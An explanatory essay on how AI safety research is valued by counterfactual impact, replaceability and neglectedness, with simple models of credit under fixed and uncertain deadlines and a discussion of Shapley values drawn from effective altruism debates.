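# Counterfactual impact and neglectedness in valuing AI safety papers

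## What it means to judge a safety paper by its counterfactual

The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Some people who plan, fund or rank AI safety research value papers by this difference. They give a paper little credit if somebody else would soon have published the same result, even when the result is correct and useful. They also tend to give low weight to topics that AI companies have commercial reasons to study.

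### Safety papers and why people score them

In a 2020 overview of research areas, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "safety" for self-driving cars as well as for machines far more intelligent than people. Those who score papers by their counterfactual impact mostly care about the narrower problem of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. A paper can therefore count as safety research and still do almost nothing to reduce that risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes research on the most likely ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and on which kinds of research could make one less likely.

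Safety papers come from dedicated safety organisations, company teams and universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count, used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract. It found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers. Researchers at Google DeepMind contributed to 107 of the safety papers, those at OpenAI to 74 and those at Anthropic to 51.

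Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the safety organisations and funders on the compilers' list. In 2019 the compilers could tie five of nine safety papers to a listed organisation or funder, and in 2026 they could tie 150 of 954. They think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to account for the drop in share. The more serious gap is that conference proceedings leave out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears. Even so, "somebody else would have done it" is easier to believe about a safety paper now than in 2019, at least on the busier topics. The same count found only nine papers on control, which is about containing a model that may be working against its operators. Researchers themselves worry that another group will publish first, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes preprint servers as a way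 to lower the odds of that.

Research is worth scoring for its effect on existential risk because time and money are short, and good machine learning research is not automatically good for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complained that the field had no systematic way to analyse this effect and offered a fifteen-question sheet for authors to fill in. The questions cover which hazards the work reduces, its indirect effects (on safety culture, say, or the cost of safety features), and whether it also makes AI systems more capable in general. No question covers whether another group would soon have found the result. The one they call counterfactual is about whether a future human-level AI would make the work obsolete. They also want safety research to improve safety more than would have happened "by default", but by this they mean the safety that arrives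 anyway as models get more capable, not the safety that other researchers would have supplied.

Replaceability does come up once in the sheets, in a worked example about training agents to behave morally in text games. The authors admit that they sped up a popular software library, which helps AI research in general, but they set this aside because similar tools already existed and so "the marginal impact was low". That may well be right, but they don't apply the same reasoning to the paper's benefits, and it is hard to see why it should apply only to harms.

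Scoring is also difficult. The 2026 count's compilers wanted to rate each paper's relevance to existential risk but gave up, because language models judged relevance poorly and human judgments sometimes contradicted each other.

### The argument in premises

The case for discounting a replaceable paper runs as follows.

1. A paper matters only through what it changes. Its value is its counterfactual impact on existential risk.
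2. Some results would soon have come anyway, often from mainstream machine learning, meaning academic and company research whose chief motive is not to reduce existential risk.
3. Commercial incentives make this likelier. If a company cannot sell a product until somebody solves a problem, it will pay people to solve it.
4. So papers on commercially useful topics deserve less credit than equally good papers on topics that nobody else would have touched.

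A result's default arrival date is when it would have appeared without the paper, and the speed-up is how much earlier it actually appeared. When premise 2 holds, the paper has made the result appear sooner, and a large part of valuing the paper is valuing that speed-up.

Premise 1 gives strange answers when two groups are about to make the same discovery, even though it sounds obviously true. Without either group, the other would still have found the result, so neither seems to have changed anything, even though together they produced it. People who prefer to divide credit among the discoverers dispute premise 1, or at least the simple way of applying it.

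Premise 2 is about how often separate groups of scientists reach the same result, and how far apart in time. A historian of science could have a view on this without caring about AI.

Most disputes specific to AI safety concern premise 3. The standard example is robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unusual inputs or inputs designed to make it fail, because companies need it before they can release products. Critics have made the same argument about interpretability. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, one sceptic argues that companies would probably have done this research without any safety movement, because customers dislike black boxes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. The dispute over whether companies would have developed it at about the same time without the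 safety researchers who worked on it concerns both premises 2 and 3.

A company with a commercial reason to solve a problem may still not publish on it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the corporate AI papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes areas such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, or core business liabilities like hallucinations and coding errors. Lawsuits had already made some of these risks expensive. Companies may do more work on these problems than they publish, so the figure is weak evidence about their effort but better evidence about what outsiders can use. A solution that stays inside one company is a poor replacement for a public paper because outsiders can't use it.

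Someone could also accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion, because it depends on two more assumptions. The first is that a short speed-up is worth little. A few months could matter enormously if they include the deadline, the date by which a safety result must exist to affect a dangerous AI system. The second is that a paper mainly changes when a result arrives. Hendrycks and Mazeika would deny that. They argue that a good benchmark can draw a whole community onto a problem, and that building safety in early can shape a technology for decades.

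### Replaceability

The reasoning comes from earlier debates about careers within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In those debates, replaceability means the degree to which someone else would have done the same work.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie would therefore save only one more life a week than her replacement. MacAskill uses this example to argue that she should take a lucrative job and donate, since whoever would otherwise hold that job would probably give away very little.

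A counterfactual estimate depends heavily on how much of the benefit would have happened anyway. In Sophie's case, nine tenths of it would happen without her. A page later, MacAskill puts that share at half for a typical graduate, as a conservative guess. That change alone raises the contribution from a tenth of the benefit to half, making it five times as large. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex in practice.

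80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that had promoted the replaceability argument, partly retracted it in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It still held that a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations has not made a difference of a hundred lives. But it objected to concluding that because someone's impact in a job is less than it looks, it must be close to nothing. Sometimes an employer cannot find anyone else suitable, and the best candidate may be much better than the second best. The person who would have taken the job also does something else useful, which Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already treated as a chain of replacements, each of which needs counting. 80,000 Hours ended the article by apologising, partly because it was concerned that it had put people off jobs in high-impact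 organisations.

Much of this applies to papers too, but the timing is different. Sophie's replacement starts straight away and does the job a bit worse, whereas a paper's replacement may be just as good or better but comes later, so the loss is mainly one of time. Todd's chain also has a counterpart, because when one group publishes first, the other can work on something else, and that work should count as part of the first paper's impact. The warning from 2015 also applies. If someone else would have found the result, the paper's impact is smaller than it appears, but that fact alone doesn't show how much smaller.

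### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Replaceability is about one person or one paper. For whole problems, effective altruists use a related tool, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) first created. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the version with numbers. It has three factors:

- Importance, or scale: how much good would it do to solve the problem?
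- Tractability, or solvability: if the effort on the problem doubled, what fraction of it would that solve?
- Neglectedness: how little effort does the problem receive already?

80,000 Hours chose the definitions so that the factors multiply:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

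The middle quantities cancel, leaving the quantity we wanted to know. The last factor is neglectedness. One more researcher in a field of ten is a 10% increase in effort; in a field of a thousand it is 0.1%. If the two problems match on the other factors, the extra researcher does a hundred times as much good in the small field. This assumes diminishing returns, where each doubling of effort produces roughly the same amount of progress, because people tend to take the easy opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* applies the same three factors to projects within a single field, as AI safety researchers do.

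Neglect is a good sign only when other people are ignoring a problem for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours points out, and not because they have looked at it and found it hopeless. Hendrycks and Mazeika list some bad reasons for neglecting a problem in AI: it concerns values that markets ignore, harms to third parties, or the far future, or it does not sound respectable. The first of these is the reverse of premise 3.

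Future effort makes neglectedness hard to judge. A topic may have five researchers today and five hundred in two years, once companies need an answer, and the argument about papers depends on such growth. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to handle this problem and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. Neglectedness is therefore best understood as how little effort a problem receives, or is expected to receive, relative to its importance.

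### Credit, choice of topic and funding

People sometimes switch between three questions without noticing: how much credit a finished paper deserves, what a researcher should work on next, and what a funder should fund. Answering each one involves comparing what actually happens with a counterfactual, but the counterfactual is different for each question.

To assign credit for a paper, a judge compares what happened with what would have happened without it, and can use hindsight. If a rival group turns out to have had the same result in draft, the paper gets less credit, even though its authors could not have known. A researcher can therefore get little credit for an excellent decision, or a lot after choosing a crowded topic by chance.

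Choosing a topic means using forecasts to compare the researcher's options. In a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris describes the job as doing technical work that will help AI developers make the best of their situation when the time comes. Importance, tractability and neglectedness are useful for this choice because they measure what the next unit of effort would achieve. They are a poor guide to how much credit an existing paper deserves. A topic may be crowded today because an early paper attracted other researchers, and it would be perverse to mark that paper down for the crowding.

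For a funder, the alternative is to spend the money elsewhere. The EA Forum entry on replaceability describes the donor's question as whether someone else would have filled the gap. Funding valuable work can be a bad use of a grant if the work would go ahead without it.

Suppose a university group publishes a test that detects hidden backdoors in language models, which are harmful behaviours that an attacker has planted and can trigger later. A company would have published an equivalent test eighteen months later. In the meantime, several developers use the group's test and catch backdoors before release, so the paper deserves substantial credit. The head of the group now considers a follow-up, but the company has since put thirty people on backdoors and would finish the same work within weeks of her. She should choose another topic, perhaps collusion between AI systems, which hardly anyone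 is studying. She applies for a grant for the new project, but her university already pays her salary and has promised her the computing time, and she will do the project either way. The funder should turn her down and back a project that needs the money.

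## How much credit is left when a result would have come later anyway

The university group in the backdoor example beat the company by eighteen months. How much credit the group deserves for that lead depends on when the test starts to be useful and when it would be too late for it to help.

Suppose a paper presents a safety result today that somebody else would otherwise have found later, at an unknown date. The simplest assumption is that, without the paper, the chance of somebody finding the result in the next month would stay the same until somebody did. If L is the yearly rate, the wait for the result would then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/L years, and the chance that nobody had found it after t years would be e^(-Lt).

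Two equally good papers can differ in how soon someone else would have found the same result. The average wait for another discoverer might be two years on a busy topic (L = 0.5) and twenty years on a quiet one (L = 0.05).

### A fixed deadline

Suppose the result matters on only one day. A company will switch on a dangerous AI system exactly T years from now, the result must exist by then, and having it earlier does no extra good. The paper makes a difference only if nobody else would have found the result before the deadline, so

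credit = exp(-LT)

as a share of the full value of having the result in time. If T is five years, the busy paper gets 0.08 and the quiet paper gets 0.78, almost ten times as much.

The discount is this steep because credit depends only on whether a rival would have published before the deadline. With a five-year deadline, a paper gets no credit if the rival would have published four years and eleven months later, but full credit if the rival would have needed another two months. On a busy topic, a rival would nearly always publish in time, and a later deadline makes this even more likely. With a ten-year deadline, the credit for the paper on the busy topic falls to 0.007.

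finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, describes problems that pay off only when somebody completes them, in the way that 99 steps of a 100-step proof are worth far less than all 100. People often talk about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, as if it were like this. finm's model is about extra effort rather than a finished result. Suppose the rest of the world will put in effort S before time runs out, and you add x. The effort required lies somewhere between a and b, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. The chance that your contribution tips the balance is then

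log((S + x)/S) ÷ log(b/a)

If a problem's difficulty could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, increasing the world's effort by 10% has a 1.4% chance of making the difference. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", which means working on the problem even though you will probably not make the difference, because the stakes can justify a small chance. The credits above are larger mainly because they go to papers that have already succeeded.

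### Benefits that build up each year

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who modelled the value of research for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that a research result usually keeps producing benefits for as long as people use it. For example, a method for catching deceptive models might prevent some harm every year.

Suppose it does the same amount of good each year until T, when it becomes obsolete. At any moment before then, the paper deserves credit only if nobody else would have found the method yet. Adding up exp(-Lt) from now until T gives

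credit = (1 - exp(-LT))/L

in years of benefit. Out of a possible five years, the busy paper gets 1.8 and the quiet paper 4.4.

The discount for working on a busy topic is mild here, since the quiet paper now earns less than three times as much as the busy one. Even on a busy topic, a rival probably won't have found the result in the first year, so the paper still earns credit for that time. The end date also limits what the quiet paper can gain, because a twenty-year lead adds nothing once the method goes out of date in year five. Without an end date, each paper's credit would be the average wait for a rival, two years against twenty, and the gap would be tenfold again.

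### A deadline that nobody knows

Nobody knows the date on which AI will become dangerous. Suppose the deadline also has a constant yearly rate of arrival, M. The paper then matters if the deadline arrives before the next discoverer does. The chance of that is the deadline's share of the two rates:

credit = M/(L + M)

If the deadline is five years away on average (M = 0.2), the busy paper gets 0.29 and the quiet one 0.80. The busy paper gets more than three times what it did with a fixed five-year deadline, because there is now a one-in-three chance that the deadline comes within two years, in which case even a short lead can be decisive.

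Cotton-Barratt wrote in a comment on finm's post that research mostly moves a solution forward in time, and that this picture fails mainly when people need the solution by a particular date. But if the date is uncertain, each bit of speed-up has some chance of getting the solution there in time, so the expected benefits again look like a steady stream.

Uncertainty about the deadline raises the busy paper's credit much only if there is a real chance that the deadline is close. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between four and six years from now, the paper gets 0.09, hardly more than with a fixed date.

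This table gives the credit for a range of waits, with a horizon of five years in each case.

| Average wait for the next discoverer | Fixed deadline (share of full value) | Benefit every year (years out of five) | Unknown deadline (share of full value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 2 years | 0.08 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
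| 20 years | 0.78 | 4.4 | 0.80 |

Five years is on the short side of expert opinion. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, with a median date of 2038. By transformative he means, roughly, powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. If that is the deadline, a constant rate of arrival that matches his one in five leaves the busy paper 0.08 of its credit and the quiet paper 0.47. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Ord discusses, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A constant rate with that median leaves the busy paper 0.26 and the quiet paper 0.78.

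People who expect dangerous AI soon should give more credit to papers on busy topics than people who expect it late, because other researchers have less time to reach the same results. Assuming a constant rate of arrival gives only rough numbers, though. With Kokotajlo's median, it implies a 16% chance that dangerous AI arrives in the first year, while his own forecast gives about 10%.

Developers also need time to put a result to use, say two years. With the fixed five-year deadline, a rival would then have to publish within three years to be of any help, so the busy paper's credit rises from 0.08 to 0.22. With the unknown deadline, it falls from 0.29 to 0.19, because the deadline may now arrive before developers can use even the earlier result. Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. His forecast implies a one-in-five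 chance that this is too late, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

### Uncertainty about the wait

Assuming a constant rate for the next discoverer is convenient, but other assumptions with the same average wait can give quite different credit. One of Cotton-Barratt's models assumes that each further doubling of total effort is equally likely to solve the problem, and that effort grows by a steady percentage every year. The solution is then equally likely to arrive in any year up to a cut-off. For the busy paper, with an average wait of two years, the cut-off is four years. Somebody is therefore certain to have found the result before a five-year deadline, so the busy paper gets no credit, while the quiet paper gets 0.88.

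A judge often cannot tell whether a topic is busy or quiet. If both seem equally likely, the correct procedure is to work out the credit in each case and then average the two, which gives 0.43. Putting the average wait of eleven years into the formula for the fixed deadline instead gives 0.63, which overstates the paper's value by about half.

It also matters how long the problem has been open. If several good groups have tried and failed, that is evidence that the problem is hard and that the next solution would come later than you would expect from the number of people working on it. Solving an old problem in a crowded topic may therefore deserve as much credit as solving one in a neglected topic.

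### Speed-up and creation

Some people doubt that getting a result sooner is worth anything. In an online dispute about RLHF, one critic argued that safety researchers' work on the method was net neutral if others would have developed it anyway. If nobody else would have, the critic said, the work was net negative, because RLHF also made AI systems more capable.

A researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the critic's reasoning, the people who scaled up language models also had no effect, since others would have done the same for their own reasons. The researcher also said that the harm to safety needs to be weighed against the benefits.

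The researcher is right about the logic. A paper whose result somebody else would have produced anyway makes no difference only if the speed-up is zero or the date doesn't matter. With a fixed deadline, the critic can be right about a particular paper, because a rival may well have produced the result in time. But nobody would know that in advance, and with an unknown deadline or yearly benefits, the expected credit for a speed-up is always above zero.

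The harm is also a speed-up, and it can be worse than it looks because it may bring the deadline closer. Suppose a paper brings a fixed five-year deadline forward by a month (estimates of ChatGPT's effect on AI progress are in weeks). The chance of having any given undiscovered safety result in time then falls by about a third of a percentage point, whether its topic is busy or quiet. The credit for the paper on the busy topic was only 0.08, so the loss across about two dozen undiscovered results of the same value would cancel it.

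Speed-ups can also be worth a great deal. Cotton-Barratt starts from the idea that if people can solve a research problem, they probably will eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. For nuclear fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research and that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year. If success were close, an extra dollar would bring it forward by about six thousandths of a second, which is worth $200. He lowers this to $22 because success may be a long way off or never come, and because each dollar saves less time as spending grows. The inputs are guesses, but all of the $22 comes from getting fusion sooner.

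Real cases of creation are hard to find. *distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on the Progress Forum, separates an idea's influence on later work from the time its discoverer saved. The discovery of oxygen had enormous influence, but Carl Wilhelm Scheele made it in 1772 and Joseph Priestley made it independently in 1774, so measured by time saved, Scheele contributed little. Richard Montague, by contrast, transformed formal semantics by applying tools from logic to the meaning of sentences, and the post's author thinks nobody else would have done this for a long time.

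A paper that produces a result many years early has still only sped it up. The difference between speeding up a result and creating it is clear only when there is a deadline and the result would otherwise have come after it.

### Chains of discovery

The formulas so far treat each result as independent. In many fields, though, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so bringing the earlier ones forward may also bring forward everything that depends on them.

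Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, always in the same order, and each is worth the same amount every year from then on. If somebody makes next year's discovery this year, and all the later ones also come a year earlier, the world stays one discovery ahead of where it would have been for as long as the discoveries continue. It gains one discovery's annual benefit in each of those years, whereas speeding up an isolated result by a year gains that benefit only once.

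In AI safety, a series of results may protect nobody until the last one arrives. Suppose developers need five results in sequence, each of which takes a year, and a paper delivers the first one six months early. The fifth then arrives after four and a half years instead of five. If the deadline is fixed at four years and nine months, the solution is ready in time only because the first paper came early. If the deadline is unknown and averages five years, there is about a 4% chance that it falls in the half-year gained. The paper then gets credit for about 4% of the value of the complete solution, even though its result is no use alone.

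How much of a lead remains at the end of the chain depends on what else affects the timing of the later steps. If the third step needs models that nobody will have built before 2029, finishing the first step early only means a longer wait before the third. If many company teams start working on the topic next year, they may finish the remaining steps so quickly that a six-month lead shrinks to a few weeks. For a topic that companies are about to take up, it is reasonable to assume that much of the lead will disappear.

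In a 2014 EA Forum essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord calls the length of such a chain its serial depth. Builders cannot start a skyscraper's tenth floor until they have built the ninth, and hiring more of them at the end does not fully make up for a late start. This is a reason to begin long research programmes early. Ord was less certain of this point than of any other in the essay, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough.

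### Displaced researchers

Besides the benefit of an earlier solution, Cotton-Barratt counts the benefit of freeing rivals to work on something else. He multiplies this second benefit by a factor for how well they will use their time. For a malaria vaccine he suggests 0.8, because displaced funders would probably choose something useful, though perhaps not quite as useful as what he could have found himself. In the cases he examined, he thought this benefit would rarely change the total by more than a factor of two. It is largest relative to the rest of the total when a solution is close.

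The discount for replaceability is heaviest on topics where a solution is close. Suppose the paper on the busy topic, with its credit of 0.08, frees a rival team to take up a project whose counterfactual impact is a fifth of the original result's full value. The paper's total credit rises to 0.28, of which 0.20 comes from the rival team's next project.

A paper can also deserve less credit because of how it redirects other researchers. If a company's team moves from safety to making models more capable because the problem now looks solved, the paper may have done harm. A rushed first paper could also persuade a more careful group to drop the subject, leaving the world with a worse method than the one that group might have published a year later.

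Credit also depends on when rivals hear about the result. Those who hear in their first month save nearly all the work, while those already drafting their own paper save almost none. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* calls the second group's duplicated effort wasted. One reader disagreed, because people who have nearly made a discovery understand it at once and can build on it sooner. That seems right, and it makes a near-tie less of a loss for the field. But it adds nothing to the first paper's credit, since the second group would have had the same understanding anyway.

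Cotton-Barratt's calculation also assumes that, until somebody solves the problem, others spend the same amount on it whatever you do. He expects this to hold in the very short term. Later, a promising result may draw people to the problem or persuade funders that less is left to do.

### AI systems as the next discoverers

The rate of discovery is unlikely to stay constant if AI systems take over research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses a claim people in AI safety sometimes make, that most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time" and work done now is marginal. Its author suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but admits that their reasoning has some logic.

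How much the claim would reduce a paper's credit depends on when the benefits come. Suppose that after four years AI systems take over safety research and find any missing result in about ten weeks on average. With a fixed deadline at five years, the quiet paper's credit falls from 0.78 to less than 0.01. With an unknown deadline that averages five years, it falls from 0.80 to 0.52. If the result brings benefits every year, the credit falls only from 4.4 years to 3.8, because people will have been using the result before AI systems could have found it.

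People don't always apply this discount evenly. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* responds to people who dismiss research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) because aligned AIs could do it later. OpenAI's alignment team planned to delegate alignment research to AIs too, possibly including the hardest parts. Anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason should also discount alignment research.

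The same author gives reasons for people to do some of the work now. They need practice to recognise good alignment research when an AI produces it, and to supply examples for training such an AI. They also learn by trying how hard the problem is, and so whether to oppose deploying certain systems at all. If each generation of AIs helps to align the next, early mistakes may carry through, so the process needs sound human input at the start. Most of this value comes from people having done the work, so an AI that could produce the same paper in 2030 wouldn't replace that value.

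Counting on automated researchers to arrive in time is also risky. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith warns that AI may become good at science in general only late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. By then, safety researchers may have lost too much of the time they needed. If the handover comes ten weeks before the fixed deadline instead of a year before, the quiet paper keeps a credit of 0.29. Much of the value of present work on neglected topics therefore depends on the unknown number of months between automated safety research and dangerous AI.

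### When to do the work

The discussion so far covers results that already exist. A researcher deciding what to do this year also has to consider whether the same effort would achieve more later. Ord's EA Forum essay discusses this question.

Ord's argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less clearly anyone can see what will help. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer might learn afterwards that AI was not the main risk, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI research was going to do the work anyway. So he treats replaceability as one of several ways early work can be wasted. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

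Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted work. The sooner people build skills and improve their organisations, the longer they benefit. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, capacity and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for the decades after that.

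He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, or that makes a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take it up. A paper that makes a subject respectable helps attract other researchers, and their presence later makes it look as if someone else would have done the same work anyway.

One reader of the essay argued for doing research sooner. If AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and most safety research will happen after the first twenty, then in the ten-year case early researchers do a large share of the work completed before AI arrives. Another reader replied that early researchers take the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, which should cancel out the advantage of starting early. That reply holds if the later researchers start before AI arrives, but in the ten-year case they start too late.

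Ord's advice also depended on having plenty of time. In 2014 he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. His own median for transformative AI is now twelve years off. When the danger is closer, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait and growth has less time to compound.

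In his 2026 essay Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a project will finish too late. He still wouldn't give up on slow projects. If somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be the best after allowing for how soon AI might arrive.

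## Dividing credit when several groups could have made the discovery

The credit formulas treat the next discoverer as a background rate when valuing a paper. But the next discoverer is usually another research group, which could ask how much credit its own work deserves, and the answers for the two groups aren't always consistent.

Suppose a safety result is worth 10, and groups A and B are each about to find it. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have produced the result anyway. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined, because it has more than one sufficient cause.

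The opposite happens when the result needs both groups. Perhaps A has a method for detecting deception and B has the only models suitable for testing it. Without either group there would be no result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10, which makes 20 for a result worth 10. (Paul Christiano complains about sums of this kind in the dispute over RLHF.)

Each figure correctly describes what would have happened without that group, but the figures aren't shares of the result's value, so they need not add up to it.

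### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which contributors could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

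Two groups can join in two orders. If either group could find the result alone, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Each group is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 5 on average. If the result needs both groups, the second to join adds 10, and each again gets 5.

Now suppose group A finds the result today, when it is worth 10, and group B alone would have found it later, when it would be worth only 6. A's counterfactual credit is 10 - 6 = 4, and B's is zero. For the Shapley value:

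- If A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds nothing.
- If B joins first, B adds 6 and A adds the remaining 4.

A therefore gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and B gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

Hart calls the value "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", so it measures what each player brings to the game before anyone has played. B therefore gets 3 for being able to find the result, even if it never writes the paper.

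With a single rival, A keeps at least half the credit, however close behind the rival is. With a fixed five-year deadline, the paper on the busy topic had a counterfactual credit of 0.08. If the whole chance of rediscovery came from one rival, that paper's Shapley credit would be 0.54. The paper on the quiet topic would get 0.89, so the gap between the two papers would shrink from almost tenfold to less than twofold.

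The discount returns as the number of rivals grows. If n other groups could each have found the result at the later date, A gets 4 + 6/(n + 1), which is 7 with one rival and 4.6 with nine. If ten groups could all have found it today, each gets 1. Someone who switches from counterfactuals to Shapley values will give much more credit to a paper with one close rival, but hardly any more to a paper on a topic that the whole industry is studying.

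The calculation can also include what B does after losing the race. If B moves on to a project worth 2, the total rises to 12, of which A gets 8 and B gets 4. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) works through a similar case, in which a charity's spending on malaria nets frees a government department to spend its money elsewhere.

### Choosing what to do

Nuño Sempere, who writes about forecasting and effective altruism, argued that people should maximise their Shapley value rather than their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to donate. A large project needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two small projects need $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors fund the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund one small project each, their counterfactual impacts are 10 each. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise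 counterfactual impact will choose the large project and do 15 units of good in total instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for a small one, so donors who maximise Shapley value will choose the small projects.

But Alice and Bob go wrong only if each expects the other to fund the large project. If Bob is going to fund a small one, Alice's $1,000 would achieve nothing at the large one, so by ordinary counterfactual reasoning she should fund the other small one. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already discussed coordination problems like this in *Reasons and Persons*, in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He thought that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group if they can, which Alice could try by phoning Bob.

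The first of the five mistakes Parfit describes is the share-of-the-total view, which credits everyone who helps produce a benefit with an equal share of it. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You and four others are available, but you could instead save ten other people by yourself. If all five of you go to the platform, your share is twenty lives. On this view, you should therefore join the others, even though they could save the miners without you and the ten other people would die.

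In another version there are only four rescuers, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred is now twenty-five, so on this view you should leave to save the fifty, and the hundred die. Parfit's own rule is to choose the act that results in the greatest benefit to people, however many others help cause that benefit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog essay, accuses a critic of effective altruism of still dividing the total this way.

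In another of Parfit's examples, you can save either J's life or K's arm. Somebody else will certainly save J if you don't, but nobody else can save K's arm. Parfit thinks you should save the arm, which seems right. A researcher who knows that a company will solve the more important problem anyway has the same reason to work on the less important one.

Ord cited Parfit's chapter in arguing against Sempere. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a comment in which Ord supposed that the other donor has already paid $1,000 towards the large project. You can now complete it and add 15 units of good, or fund a small project and add 10. Simply comparing Shapley values favours the small project, which does less good. Ord suggested using Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live", and treating everyone else's decisions as fixed.

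Sempere replied that this would leave Ord open to manipulation, since anyone who wanted his money for a pet charity could commit first. That worry is reasonable for a large donor who gives every year, but it matters less to a researcher choosing a topic, because rival groups rarely start projects to influence her.

Sempere also applied the Shapley formula to Parfit's rescues and got the right answers. With his inputs for the five rescuers, your value is 28 if you save the ten and 26 if you stand on the platform. This works because he holds fixed what every smaller group could have achieved and changes only what all five do. You get a fifth of any change in the total, so your value is highest when the total is highest. Parfit's rule already favours the act that gives the highest total, so for a single choice with other people's behaviour fixed, the formula adds nothing to a plain counterfactual.

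### Several groups deciding at once

Counterfactuals are harder to use when nobody's behaviour is fixed yet. David Manheim's essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* uses the example of Covid vaccines. Western regulators approved three in December 2020, so in hindsight each made little difference, because the other two would have existed without it. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success beforehand, a given team had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine was 87.5%. Manheim thinks funders who rely on the smaller figures will undervalue the work. The Shapley value gives each team a third of 87.5%, or about 29%.

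One commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. If the others might drop out, the figure is higher. And if all three teams want the same thing, they can talk to each other and agree how many should try. The commenter supposed that success is worth 8 and that each attempt costs 2:

| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Expected value after costs | Change from adding the last team |
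|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 | -1 |

The third team does more harm than good. Yet when all three are deciding, each has a Shapley value of about 0.33 after costs, so all three will go ahead if they check only that this value is positive. Another commenter objected that the teams should compare it with the value of their other options. That would help if those options were good, but it wouldn't guarantee the right number of teams.

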